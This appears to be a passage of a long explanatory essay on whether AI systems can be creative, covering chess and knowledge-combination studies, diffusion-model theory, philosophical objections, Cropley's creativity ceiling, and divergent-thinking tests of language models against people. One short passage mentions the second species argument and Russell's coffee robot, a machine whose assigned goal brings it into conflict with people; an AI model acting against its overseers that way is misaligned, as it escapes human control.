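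The model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform them. Its training games contained less varied moves, and a majority vote corrects mistakes only when most players don't make the same ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 plays like a player rated 1,500 who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1,500 and 2,000. They also say their results offer no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond those of human experts. A majority vote would never have produced move 37, since hardly any human would have chosen it.

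Models can also combine what different people know. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, invented a world of fictional facts and simulated experts who each knew some of them. They trained language models on what the experts wrote. When each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Combining answers this way works like a vote, so it fails if most people share the same misconception. But even then, a model could become almost perfectly accurate if it had enough specialists to learn from and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

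The hardest questions required combining two facts when no single expert knew both. To name the mayor of the town where someone was born, for example, the model might need one expert's knowledge of the person and another's of the town. The model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple statistical shortcut. When it wrote out the intermediate step (here, the name of the town), it answered more than 60% correctly. This is a very modest form of combinational creativity, because the experts' knowledge already implied the answers. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

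### New images from imperfect learning

Researchers have explained in more detail how image generators produce pictures that are not in their training data. Many generators are diffusion models. Developers add noise to training images until nothing recognisable remains, and train a neural network to reverse the process. The network learns a score function, which gives the direction of change that would make a noisy image more probable. To make a new picture, the program starts from random noise and follows these directions step by step.

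A network that learned the score function perfectly would only reproduce its training images. If a noisy picture were slightly closer to one training image than to the others, the function would pull it towards that image, more strongly as it got closer, until the two matched. The network can therefore produce new pictures only if it doesn't perfectly learn the function its developers trained it to learn.

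Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, traced this failure to two features of convolutional networks, a common design for processing images. The change to each pixel depends only on nearby pixels, and the same rule applies everywhere in the picture. Different parts of a picture can therefore develop towards different training images, producing a mosaic of small patches that may come from any position in any training image.

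Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. A perfect learner could produce only those two. A system that works with neighbourhoods of 3 by 3 pixels can produce an enormous number of black-and-white patterns in which each pixel matches the majority colour in its neighbourhood.

Kamb and Ganguli then used the theory to predict individual pictures, giving their formula and a trained network the same starting noise. Across four collections of small images, the formula typically accounted for about 90% or more of the variation in a picture. It also reproduced trousers with three legs. These can appear because, late in the process, each part of a picture depends on an area less than about five pixels wide, so separate areas can each turn into a leg even if the trousers already have two.

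The formula is less accurate for networks with attention, a mechanism that connects distant parts of an image. For one such network, it typically accounted for about 77% of the variation. Attention seems to turn the mosaics into coherent objects, but the theory does not explain how.

*Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models* (Chen, 2026), a July 2026 post on Google's research blog, drew more public attention to the subject. It described the creativity of image generators as a mathematical consequence of how neural networks learn. Creative Bloq's *Google thinks maths proves its AI is genuinely creative… but is it?* presented this as a claim to have proved that image generators invent new images. The underlying work, *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025), is more modest and mainly analyses training data that lie evenly along a straight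 line.

Chen's simplest case has two training points, −1 and +1. The perfect score function pulls points left of zero towards −1 and points right of zero towards +1, with a sudden change at zero. Neural networks tend to learn a smoother version, partly because developers often penalise large weights, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. Under this version, points in the middle no longer move all the way to −1 or +1.

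When the process starts, the pull toward each training point is at full strength only within a distance δ (delta) of that point. A point that starts at x, between −(1 − δ) and 1 − δ, ends at x / (1 − δ). Any other point ends at the nearer training point. If δ is 0.2, a point that starts at 0.4 ends at 0.5, whereas the perfect score function would take it to 1. The value 0.5 was not in the training data.

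Chen argues that in real images, smoothing weakens the pull towards particular training pictures but hardly weakens the pull towards realistic pictures in general. The output can therefore be both plausible and new. Chen calls this kind of blending "a simplest form of meaningful creativity" and describes the work as an initial effort.

Creative Bloq objects that blending two images is not the same as having something to say. A more practical limitation is that the smoothing does not favour better blends. A blend may turn out better or worse than both originals, as can happen when a cook mixes two recipes. Imperfect learning can supply variation, as imperfect copying does in Henrich's model, but a person or process still has to select the better blends.

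### Dates and fields without a verifier

The argument from physical brains to creative machines doesn't show when such machines will exist, even if every step is correct. Boden accepted that a computer could in principle make a subtle joke but advised her readers not to expect one soon. At that time, her best example of a program that combined ideas was JAPE, which made puns of a kind that every eight-year-old knows. The argument was as sound then as it is now, so only evidence about particular machines can show how much progress they have made.

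Progress may also differ greatly between fields, because many lack a good verifier. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the theorem is interesting. A drug trial can take years. There is no agreed test for a novel or a joke. Boden points out that a joke can be in bad taste because it reminds people of a tragedy, and a program would have to recognise that connection too.

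Developers can train a model on human ratings instead, but it then learns to produce what people like when they rate it, which may not be what they come to value later. Supporters of the argument can reply that judgement is a mental ability like any other, so machines could learn it too. But machines would have to learn it largely from people, who often take a long time to recognise original work. For example, few of Van Gogh's contemporaries wanted to buy his paintings.

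## The case that machines cannot match human creativity

Good taste is one of many things that people have said no machine could have or do. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) listed others, such as having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing "something really new". He thought people believed these claims because the machines they had seen were ugly, specialised and repetitive, and they assumed that all machines must be like that.

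Some of the more careful critics argue that a machine only carries out orders or has no intentions of its own. Others argue that it cannot explain anything or merely imitates what people have already done.

### Following orders

Ada Lovelace gave the best-known version of the first objection in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine could not "originate anything" but could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

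On Lovelace's view, a machine can produce new results, but all the originality lies in the instructions. Her notes set out how the Analytical Engine could calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many mathematical formulas. Once people had supplied the steps, the machine could have continued to numbers that nobody had worked out.

Turing replied that people's originality is open to the same doubt, because someone's "original" work may have grown from a seed planted by a teacher. He also said that machines often surprised him. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict its response to an untried number. He argued that people underestimate machines because they mistakenly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences.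 Someone can know the rules of chess perfectly, for example, without knowing the best opening move.

Surprise alone is weak evidence of creativity, since dice rolls are surprising too. Turing's argument about learning is stronger. He proposed building a simple machine, like a child's mind, and teaching it partly through rewards and punishments. He predicted that its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. This describes modern AI well. DeepMind's programmers could not have ordered AlphaGo to play move 37, because they did not know it was a good move. They programmed AlphaGo to learn and search, which is how it found the move.

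Turing also asked whether a machine could build on an idea. In most minds, he suggested, an idea from outside produces on average less than one further idea, so the activity dies away, as it does in a nuclear pile below critical size. In a few minds, one idea can lead to a whole theory. If each idea leads to 0.5 more on average, a single idea produces an expected total of two, counting itself. At 0.9 the total is ten, and at 1 or above it has no limit. Turing did not claim to know whether a machine could reach that point. Part of Lovelace's objection still applies, because a program may find answers that nobody specified but stop as soon as it finishes the task it was given.

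### Intention and curiosity

Some philosophers accept that machines make new and valuable things but deny that this makes the machines creative. Berys Gaut points out that an oyster can make a beautiful new pearl, yet nobody calls the oyster creative. In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, Lindsay Brainard asks what the oyster lacks.

Brainard starts from Gaut's principle that creative people cannot know in advance both exactly what they will make and how they will make it. She imagines two carpenters building dollhouses. One follows a plan from a library book exactly, while the other starts with a vague idea, tries things out and changes them to suit her taste. Both dollhouses may be beautiful, but Brainard thinks only the second carpenter is creative, because that carpenter discovers something as she works.

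Brainard concludes that "AI can create, but it cannot be creative," because creativity requires agency and curiosity. Agency requires intention, which a houseplant lacks even though it does not grow towards a window by accident. Creative work also reveals what its maker values. Brainard had ChatGPT write a sonnet about cheese, and the result was funny and recognisably a sonnet. But ChatGPT cannot taste cheese, so the poem's praise expresses no liking for it. Curiosity is the motivation to learn or understand something. Brainard argues that ChatGPT pursues nothing until somebody tells it to, and that it does not matter to the model whether it learns.

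Her argument covers only the language models available to the public in 2023, and part of it is now out of date. She relied on a report that GPT-4 had no equivalent of a scratchpad for working through problems and reviewed its answers only when a user asked. Developers have since trained models to write out long chains of reasoning, check them and try other approaches before answering.

Developers can also build something that works like curiosity. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues rewarded a program for reaching situations whose outcomes it predicted badly. The program learned to get through part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* without any reward from the game. Brainard could answer that the program still did not care what it found, but the disagreement would then be about the machine's feelings rather than its behavior.

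Holyoak (2026) stresses the role of autonomy in creativity, which includes choosing one's own goals and judging one's own work. He also notes that some theorists, himself included, have argued that creativity depends on emotion and subjective experience, and that no non-biological computer could ever have these. If they are right, even a machine that wrote better symphonies than any composer would not be creative.

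What machines can produce matters more to the question of power than whether they count as creative. The value in the standard definition of creativity also need not be moral. Xie (2025), in *Human Creativity and AI*, reports Gaut's distinction between being good and being good of its kind. Under this distinction, even a sophisticated instrument of torture can be valuable as an instrument of torture. A machine that invented such things without intention or curiosity would still give somebody new power.

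Agency does affect who gets that power, because a machine that never sets its own goals invents things for whoever gives it instructions, at least while that person can control it. The second species argument requires the machine itself to come into conflict with people. Russell's coffee robot shows that this could happen even if people chose the machine's goal, so a lack of self-chosen goals gives only limited protection.

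In the arts, a work's value can depend partly on who made it. Brainard quotes the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro, who said that stories are about one person telling another how something feels and asking whether it feels the same to them. She also describes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Simon Colton, in which a company generates 10,000 symphonies in an hour, each of which experts would call a work of genius if a human had composed it. Colton predicts that the classical music world would take little interest. If he is right, machine music might lack something that listeners want from human music. But this limit would not apply to vaccines or computer programs, because people don't use them to feel close to their inventors.

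### Acceptance by a community

In MIT Technology Review's *A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist* (2019), the Harvard philosopher Sean Dorrance Kelly gives a social version of the objection, arguing that ideas count as creative only if a community accepts them as good. He adds that people in one period may admire ideas that people in another dismiss as ridiculous. His essay opens with a 1913 riot in Vienna during an orchestral song by Alban Berg, whose music later entered the concert repertoire.

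Kelly thinks people cannot accept a machine's work in the same way. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2019), he writes that a monkey who typed out *Othello* by accident would not be a great playwright. Similarly, if we know a work came from an arbitrary act or an algorithm, we cannot take it as expressing "a vision for human good". He allows that people might one day call machines creative, but says this would only mean "we will have denigrated ourselves".

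The blog post *AI and creativity* objects that no evidence could then count against Kelly. If people reject machine art, he is right, and if they embrace it, they have lowered themselves. The blogger agrees with him that machines have a disadvantage in art, which often depends on shared human experience, but thinks he goes too far about games and mathematics. Kelly accepts that AlphaGo was creative in an important sense, but he sets games apart because winning is an objective measure of success. That exception would also cover engineering, medicine and war, which have fairly objective measures of success and matter more to power than painting does.

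Ideas about who can be creative have also changed before. Bozenhard writes in *Criss-Crossing Creativity* that the ancient Greeks thought the Muses spoke through poets, and so did not regard poets as the originators of their poems. This is why the *Odyssey* begins by asking a Muse to sing. Most people now credit the human poet, but the poem is the same. A community's decision about who deserves credit for a work does not change what the work can do.

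### New explanations

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, raises an objection about what machines can do. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that human creativity consists of creating new explanations. A good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that it is difficult to change its details and still account for the facts. The Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves for her daughter is easy to vary, since a different god with a different grievance would explain winter equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to replace, because it explains both why the seasons occur and why the southern hemisphere has summer while the northern has winter.

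Deutsch argues that extending past patterns cannot produce explanations of this kind. In a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, he recalled that every current calendar he had seen showed a year beginning with 19, until they began with 20. He was not surprised, because he knew how calendars work. The example shows that simple repetition is a poor guide, but it is less effective against modern models, because a program that had learned to count would also predict 2000 after 1999. A system's predictions depend on which pattern it has learned, and some patterns come close to the real rule.

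AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, supports Deutsch better. Brainard quotes the science writer Philip Ball, who objected in 2020 that AlphaFold had found correlations in about 170,000 known structures but revealed nothing about how proteins fold. Biologists can use its predictions to develop drugs, but someone still has to explain how the folding happens.

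However, AlphaFold's designers built it to predict shapes, so its failure to explain mechanisms shows little about other kinds of AI. Language models produce explanations all the time, but it is harder to tell whether any of them are both new and good. The new proofs that models have recently found are relevant because a proof can show why a statement is true as well as that it is true. In a public conversation in Berlin in September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch about a future model that worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain how and why it had done so. Deutsch agreed that this would change his mind.

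Deutsch thinks that a computer with the right program could do anything a brain can, including create, but that nobody yet knows how to write that program. He also thinks that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone could explain. If he is right, no machine could have ideas forever beyond human understanding, and a creative machine would be a person like us, possibly with a faster mind and a larger memory.

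This would rule out a difference in kind as great as the one Deutsch sees between humans and chimpanzees, but it would do little to reassure anyone worried about power. A general who has a year to plan for each day his opponent has holds a large advantage, even if the two are equally intelligent. Universality is also a claim about what people could understand with unlimited time, and in practice no one could finish an explanation that takes 10,000 years to read. Deutsch can answer that people use computers to add speed and memory, as they already do for long calculations, but that helps only as long as people can direct the computers and check their output.

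### Imitation and innovation

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik also argue that present models lack something essential, which even young children have. They say that language models are very good at passing on what people already know, whereas children explore the world and discover new things about it. This is the psychological side of the view, which Gopnik and others later developed, that large models are cultural technologies.

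One of their tests is to find a new use for a familiar object. Suppose someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People most readily associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot works better because the person can trace round its base. A separate question is which object goes best with a compass. A system that has learned only which things usually go together should do well on this second question and badly on the first.

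Children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85% of the time, and adults about 96%. GPT-4 chose it about 76% of the time. An OpenAI model from late 2022 chose it less than 10% of the time, well below the roughly one-third expected from guessing, presumably because it followed the more familiar association. These results support the researchers' claim about the older model, but they are much weaker evidence of a lasting barrier, because GPT-4 came out only a few months later and closed most of the gap with the children. The comparison was also not quite equal, because the children saw animations and the models received only text.

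A second kind of test measures learning from experiment. Children place objects on a machine that lights up for some of them, and try to work out what makes it light up. Sometimes one object is enough, and sometimes it takes two together. Children soon found the rule by trying different combinations, but language models given descriptions of the children's trials often failed to find it. This task is closer to scientific discovery than choosing a teapot is, because nobody can solve it by remembering which objects usually go together.

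Yiu and colleagues are right that a model which only reads cannot check its ideas against the world. But developers can connect a model to a computer or a laboratory, so that it can run experiments and see the results. Imitating people also does not always limit a model to their level, since some of the chess models in *Transcendence* outplayed the people they imitated. Yiu and colleagues did not present the gap as permanent either, since the title of their 2023 paper refers to what models cannot do "(Yet)".

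### Cropley's ceiling

David Cropley claims to have calculated a fixed limit on the creativity of language models, at least those of the current design. According to his employer, the University of South Australia (2025), that limit is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. He says an LLM "never will" produce something truly original and effective, though skilled writers, artists and designers occasionally can.

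Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, explains the calculation. Cropley applies the two conditions of the standard definition to the way a model chooses its next word. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" is effective because it fits, but everyone expects it. "Red wrench" would be new, but it makes little sense. Cropley therefore treats a word's probability, p, as its effectiveness and 1 − p as its novelty. He multiplies the two to get creativity:

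Creativity = p × (1 − p)

| Effectiveness (p) | Novelty (1 − p) | Creativity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The same formula can be written as 0.25 − (p − 0.5)². A square is never negative, so the score is at most 0.25, and it reaches 0.25 only when p is 0.5. Cropley places a score of 0.25 at the boundary between everyday amateur creativity and professional work.

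The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends entirely on the assumption that effectiveness and novelty always add to 1. A perfect score would require a word to be both certain and impossible. If we scored Shakespeare by how well a reader could predict each of his words, he could not get above 0.25 either. Cropley avoids this result for people by allowing them to combine high novelty with high effectiveness, but he scores models with a formula in which one must fall as the other rises.

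Probability is also a poor measure of effectiveness. Suppose that ten different words would each continue a story perfectly and the model gives each a probability of 10%. The formula would give each word an effectiveness of only 0.1. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play Move 37 about once in 10,000 times, which would make its effectiveness 0.0001, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game. Developers can also make an unusual but good answer more probable by rewarding a model for solutions that work. The model's probabilities then no longer measure how much the answer would surprise a person.

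A word can also be unlikely without expressing a new idea. "The cat sat on the ottoman" is less predictable than "the cat sat on the mat", but it is hardly more original. "The continents move" expressed a revolutionary idea in three ordinary words. Ideas usually take many words to express, and a text can be very improbable as a whole even if each word is fairly predictable. If a model writes 100 words and gives each a probability of 0.5, the probability of that exact text is less than one in a million trillion trillion. The formula would then give the whole text a novelty of almost 1 and an effectiveness of almost 0, however good it was.

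Even the figure of 0.25 depends on how Cropley combines novelty and effectiveness. If he had used the square root of their product, a common kind of average, the ceiling would be 0.5. Dolan notes that the straight-line relation between the two is a simplification, and that Cropley assumes a standard way of choosing words. Cropley does not account for every prompting strategy, for people editing the results, or for a program generating many candidates and a verifier picking the best.

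Cropley may still be right that industries which rely heavily on language models will end up with formulaic work, because a model that usually picks likely words tends towards familiar phrases. But his formula cannot show that a model will never produce something both original and excellent. Even a large number of mediocre stories would not prove that claim, because a single clear counterexample would refute it.

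## Tests of original thinking: models against people

Researchers can test at least part of Cropley's claim that language models cannot be more creative than an average person. They have given models existing psychological tests of divergent thinking, which means producing many different ideas from one starting point. Divergent thinking is only one part of creativity, but the tests take a few minutes and a computer can score people and models by the same rule.

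### How the tests work

The Divergent Association Task (DAT) asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible in meaning and use. Proper names and technical terms do not count. A program looks up each word in a collection of word vectors called GloVe. A word vector is a long list of numbers that summarises which other words tend to appear near that word in a huge body of text, so words with similar uses have similar vectors. The program then works out the cosine similarity of each pair, which is near 1 when two words have very similar uses and near 0 when they have little to do with each other. The formula is:

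DAT score = 100 × (1 − average similarity of all pairs)

Suppose that someone writes only three words: cat, dog and thimble. If the similarities are 0.80 for cat and dog, 0.15 for cat and thimble, and 0.10 for dog and thimble, the average is 0.35 and the score is 65. Now replace dog with volcano, which has a similarity of 0.10 to cat and 0.05 to thimble. The average falls to 0.10 and the score rises to 90. (These similarities are invented to keep the sums simple.)

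Researchers usually score the first seven valid words, so a few spelling mistakes do not invalidate a list. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores typically fall between 50 and 100, and that people with high scores tend to do better at finding unusual uses for objects and at solving insight and analytical problems. Jay Olson, who helped develop the test, says in the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* that his team tried it on models because companies keep claiming that their newest model is the most creative, but nobody has a robust way to check.

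The Alternate Uses Task (AUT), which is older and messier, asks for as many creative uses as possible for a common object, usually within a few minutes. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives building a house as a typical use for a brick and using it as a paperweight as a more creative one. Researchers may count the ideas (fluency), count the different kinds of use (flexibility), measure the detail (elaboration) and rate how unusual the ideas are (originality). Human judges traditionally rated originality, but many researchers now use the distance in meaning between the object and the idea, or a language model trained on human ratings. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such model, OCSAI, has a correlation of 0.81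 with human raters.

AUT instructions vary so much that a model could do well on one version and badly on another, so two scores may not be comparable. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, told participants that their ideas could be silly and did not have to be practical. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) prompted models for "distinct, feasible uses" of a rope, in phrases of one to five words.

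Early AUT results were mixed. In one comparison that Domanti and colleagues list, 42 psychology students had more original ideas than GPT-3, but GPT-3's ideas were more useful. In another, six later chatbots did about as well as 100 people, though 9% of the people did better than the chatbots. In a third, three chatbots beat the average of 256 people, but the best people equalled or beat the chatbots.

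### GPT-4 against 151 people

Hubert and colleagues found one of the clearest early cases of a model outscoring people. They paid 151 people in the United States $8 each to take several tests online, and ran 151 separate sessions with GPT-4. On the AUT, people had three minutes to think of uses for a fork and three for a rope. A model can list ideas almost endlessly, so if a person gave six valid ideas, the researchers told the corresponding GPT-4 session to give six.

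GPT-4's ideas were further in meaning from the object than people's ideas were. For the rope, GPT-4's ideas averaged 0.79 on a scale of semantic distance, compared with 0.68 for people's. On the DAT, GPT-4 averaged 84.56 (standard deviation 3.05) and people averaged 76.95 (standard deviation 6.13). If the human scores follow a normal distribution, GPT-4's average was higher than about 89% of them.

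That percentage depends heavily on which people GPT-4 is compared with. Zhuo and colleagues pooled DAT results from 26,585 people in 159 countries or regions, who averaged 80.86 with a standard deviation of 6.58. The same GPT-4 score, 84.56, would be higher than only about 71% of theirs.

Effort may explain some of the difference between groups of volunteers. Someone who takes a half-hour online survey for $8 has little reason to search hard for an original use for a fork, while a model does not get bored. Carolus, Koch and Feng (2025), in *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, found that people kept up with AI better on the AUT when they had more time and better instructions.

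### A hundred thousand volunteers

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues used DAT results from a far larger group, 100,000 people in five English-speaking countries, about four-fifths of them in the United States. The sample was split equally between men and women and among five age groups. These people had heard about the test from the news, social media or friends and taken it on its official website, so many of them were probably curious about their own creativity. Each model took the test 500 times, each time in a new conversation.

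GPT-4 scored above the human average. Google's GeminiPro did not differ significantly from people, and most other models in the main comparison scored lower. GPT-4-turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, did clearly worse than the original. In a longer list of models released up to June 2025, several leading models beat the human average, but none reached the average of the top half of people.

Changing the settings and instructions also changed the scores. At the highest of three temperatures, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, which was higher than the scores of 72% of people. Asking for words with varied etymologies raised its score, and asking for opposites lowered it. This makes sense because opposites such as light and darkness appear in similar contexts and so have similar vectors.

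To check that the models were following the DAT instructions, the researchers also asked them simply to list ten words. Every model scored higher with the DAT instructions, which suggests the models were not just producing arbitrary lists.

Yet the models repeated words across lists far more than people did. GPT-4 included "microscope" in 70% of its lists and "elephant" in 60%, and GPT-4-turbo included "ocean" in more than 90%. The most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of lists. The DAT does not penalise this repetition because it scores each list separately, so a model that gave the same high-scoring list 500 times would have a high average. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues reply that GPT-4's success did not depend on one good list, since at higher temperatures it repeated fewer words and scored higher.

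### Similar averages, different spreads

Another large comparison seems to contradict GPT-4's win. Shen and Uzzi, who describe it in *Human versus Machine Creativity* (2026), worked on it with two colleagues and published it in *Nature Human Behaviour*. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) reports that it covered 9,198 people and 215,542 model responses, and that people scored slightly higher on average. The difference must be small, because *Beating the Bot* (2026), an article in the University of Hong Kong's magazine *HKU Bulletin*, gives both averages as about 79.

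The two results are compatible. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that the best models outscored the average person, whereas Shen and Uzzi's headline result pools many models. If GPT-4 scores well above the human average and several other models score below it, the models as a group can have about the same average as people. The human samples also differed. Shen and Uzzi's participants came from Asia, North America, Europe and Australia, while Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' participants all came from English-speaking countries and had sought out the test.

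All the models that Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues tested had learned from human text, but their scores ranged from well below the human average to above it. Such training is therefore not enough to explain the equal averages, although Shen told HKU Bulletin that models should score the same as people on average because they learn from human text. The nearly exact tie may partly depend on which models the researchers included.

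The spread of scores is more revealing. People scored from about 35 to 95 and models only from about 70 to 85. Suppose that scores in both groups are normally distributed around an average of 79, with a standard deviation of 6.6 for people, as in Zhuo's data, and 3 for models, as for GPT-4 in Hubert's. About one person in 21 would then score above 90, compared with about one model response in 8,000. About one person in 12 would score below 70, compared with about one model response in 740. A model would therefore be better for getting an acceptable list every time, but a large group of people would be more likely to produce the best list.

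Telling models to be creative did not reliably help. In *A preliminary, large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential*, a draft of the same study, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) told models to take the test as if they were creative geniuses such as Leonardo da Vinci or Marie Curie, and the models' scores fell.

### Why losing to the top half can mean beating most people

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that the average score of the top half of people was higher than every model's score. Very high scores pull that average up, so a model could fall below it and still outscore more than half of the people tested. The researchers also used the same scores to select the top half and to compare it with the models.

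In a normal distribution, the top half averages 0.80 standard deviations above the overall mean. A score higher than 72% of people's, as GPT-4's was at high temperature, is only 0.58 standard deviations above the mean. GPT-4 therefore scores below the top half's average, even though it outscores 22 of every 50 people in that half.

| Group of people | Average of the group, in standard deviations above the mean | Share of all people a model must beat to match it |
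|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 79% |
| Top quarter | 1.27 | 90% |
| Top tenth | 1.75 | 96% |

Luck makes the comparison even harder for the model. A person's score on a single list depends partly on which words happen to come to mind, so many of the people with the highest scores were lucky, and their average would fall if they took the test again. If scores on two attempts correlated at 0.7, people in the top half on the first attempt would average 0.7 × 0.80, or 0.56, standard deviations above the mean on the second, very slightly below GPT-4's 0.58. GPT-4's figure hardly depends on luck because it is an average over 500 lists. A fairer study would pick the top half with one test and compare them with models on another.

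These results do not show that GPT-4 matches the most creative people. After the same correction for luck, the top tenth of people would still average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, roughly twice GPT-4's lead. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues go further and conclude that AI is unlikely to take over the most demanding creative jobs. A test that involves listing ten unrelated nouns cannot support that conclusion, because making such lists is not part of a novelist's or designer's job.

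### The size of the advantage

*Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026) puts results from different tests on one scale, Hedges' g. This is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, with a small correction for sample size. A positive value here means the model did better.

| Task | What the researchers measured | g |
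|---|---|---|
| AUT, Hubert and colleagues | Originality | 2.61 |
| AUT, another study | Originality | 0.70 |
| Interpreting ambiguous figures | Flexibility | 0.74 |
| Interpreting ambiguous figures | Creativity as rated by people | −1.31 |
| DAT, against the average person | Distance between words | 0.52 |
| DAT, against the top half | Distance between words | −0.88 |

The two rows on ambiguous figures come from the same sessions, in which ChatGPT and human participants said what abstract shapes might represent. The model's interpretations varied more in meaning, but people rated the human ones much more creative. The scoring method alone can therefore determine which side does better.

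The small spread in GPT-4's scores is a likelier explanation for the largest AUT result than the unfair comparison that Huang and colleagues suggest. Its scores for the rope had a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.06 for people, and a smaller spread makes g larger for the same gap. Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have written a long list of ideas that the researchers then cut down, but Hubert and colleagues say they told GPT-4 in advance how many ideas to give. The choice of volunteers also matters. On the DAT, the averages in Hubert's study imply a g of about 1.6 for GPT-4, three times the 0.52 that Huang and colleagues calculate from the larger study.

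A narrow spread also exaggerates GPT-4's defeat by the top half. In a normal distribution, scores in the top half vary only about 0.6 times as much as scores overall, so the same gap in points gives a larger g against the top half than against everyone. GPT-4 was therefore not necessarily much further from the top half than from the average, despite g values of −0.88 and 0.52.

### Larger and newer models

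These results come mostly from old models, and newer ones are much better at tasks with checkable answers. Zhuo and colleagues tested whether larger models also score higher on divergent thinking. They gave the DAT 700 times to each of 35 models, ranging from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters (weights). Scores rose by about 1.5 points on average with each tenfold increase in size, but a curve that flattened at large sizes fitted the data better than a straight line. The pattern held at other sampling temperatures and when the OpenAI and Anthropic models were excluded.

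The curve that Zhuo and colleagues fitted is quadratic, so it must eventually turn downwards if its squared term is negative. It therefore cannot show whether the scores of very large models level off or fall. Models can also improve without getting larger. *CreativityNeuro* (2026), a study of six small open models, reports higher DAT scores after its researchers adjusted the models' existing weights. This suggests that a low score may reflect how developers trained a model rather than a limit on what it can do.

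In *Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?*, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) tested 14 widely used models on the DAT and the AUT and found no evidence that models had become more creative over time. Perhaps developers have had little reason to train for creativity, since customers more often want correct code than the kind of answers these tests reward.

As of early October 2026, no published study seems to have directly compared people with that year's leading models on the DAT or AUT. Patel and colleagues gave the AUT to 68 models released up to July 2026, but they measured how similar the answers were to one another and did not include people. *CreativityNeuro* reports human percentiles, but only for models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Zhuo and colleagues show the human average as a reference line, but they analyze size and do not test whether any particular model beats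 people. Claims that the newest models now outscore people on these tests, or still score below the best people, are therefore extrapolations from older models.

### What a high score means for a machine

A test that works for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. Grip strength, for example, is a fair guide to an older person's general health because muscles, nerves and heart tend to decline together. A bench vice has none of these, so its strong grip is not a sign of health. Similarly, the DAT predicts other creative abilities in people because those abilities tend to go together in human minds, but they may not go together in a language model.

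*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) found that a program that picks nouns at random from a dictionary database beats language models on the DAT. The researchers replaced GloVe with word vectors that are less sensitive to rare words, and with this scoring no family of models beat the random nouns at any temperature.

A person could also cheat by opening a dictionary at random, but the instructions say to think of the words oneself. This is hard because one word calls up related words, as "cat" leads to "dog", and a high score shows that someone can escape these associations. A computer can easily produce random words, so we learn much less from its score. GPT-4's higher score at high temperature is therefore hard to interpret, because raising the temperature adds randomness. That random nouns can score well also weakens the DAT as evidence against Cropley,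 because the test measures only novelty, not effectiveness.

The tests may also appear in the models' training data. Nakajima and colleagues asked models to list ten words that maximise their DAT score, without explaining what the DAT rewards. Most families of models scored higher than they did with the normal instructions, so their training data almost certainly included descriptions of the test. The AUT is decades older, and published answers for bricks and paper clips are easy to find. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the AUT results as upper limits and recommend using tasks created after a model's training has ended.

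Nakajima and colleagues designed a conditional version of the DAT to bring back the second condition of creativity. Test-takers get a cue word and must give ten words that relate to it but differ from one another. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". A program measures how far the answers are from one another and how close they are to the cue, so random words no longer succeed. Families of smaller models often did best. The more advanced ones stayed closer to the cue but gave less varied answers, perhaps because developers train them to be helpful and relevant. The test improves on the original DAT, but finding words related to a cue is still much easier than producing something useful.

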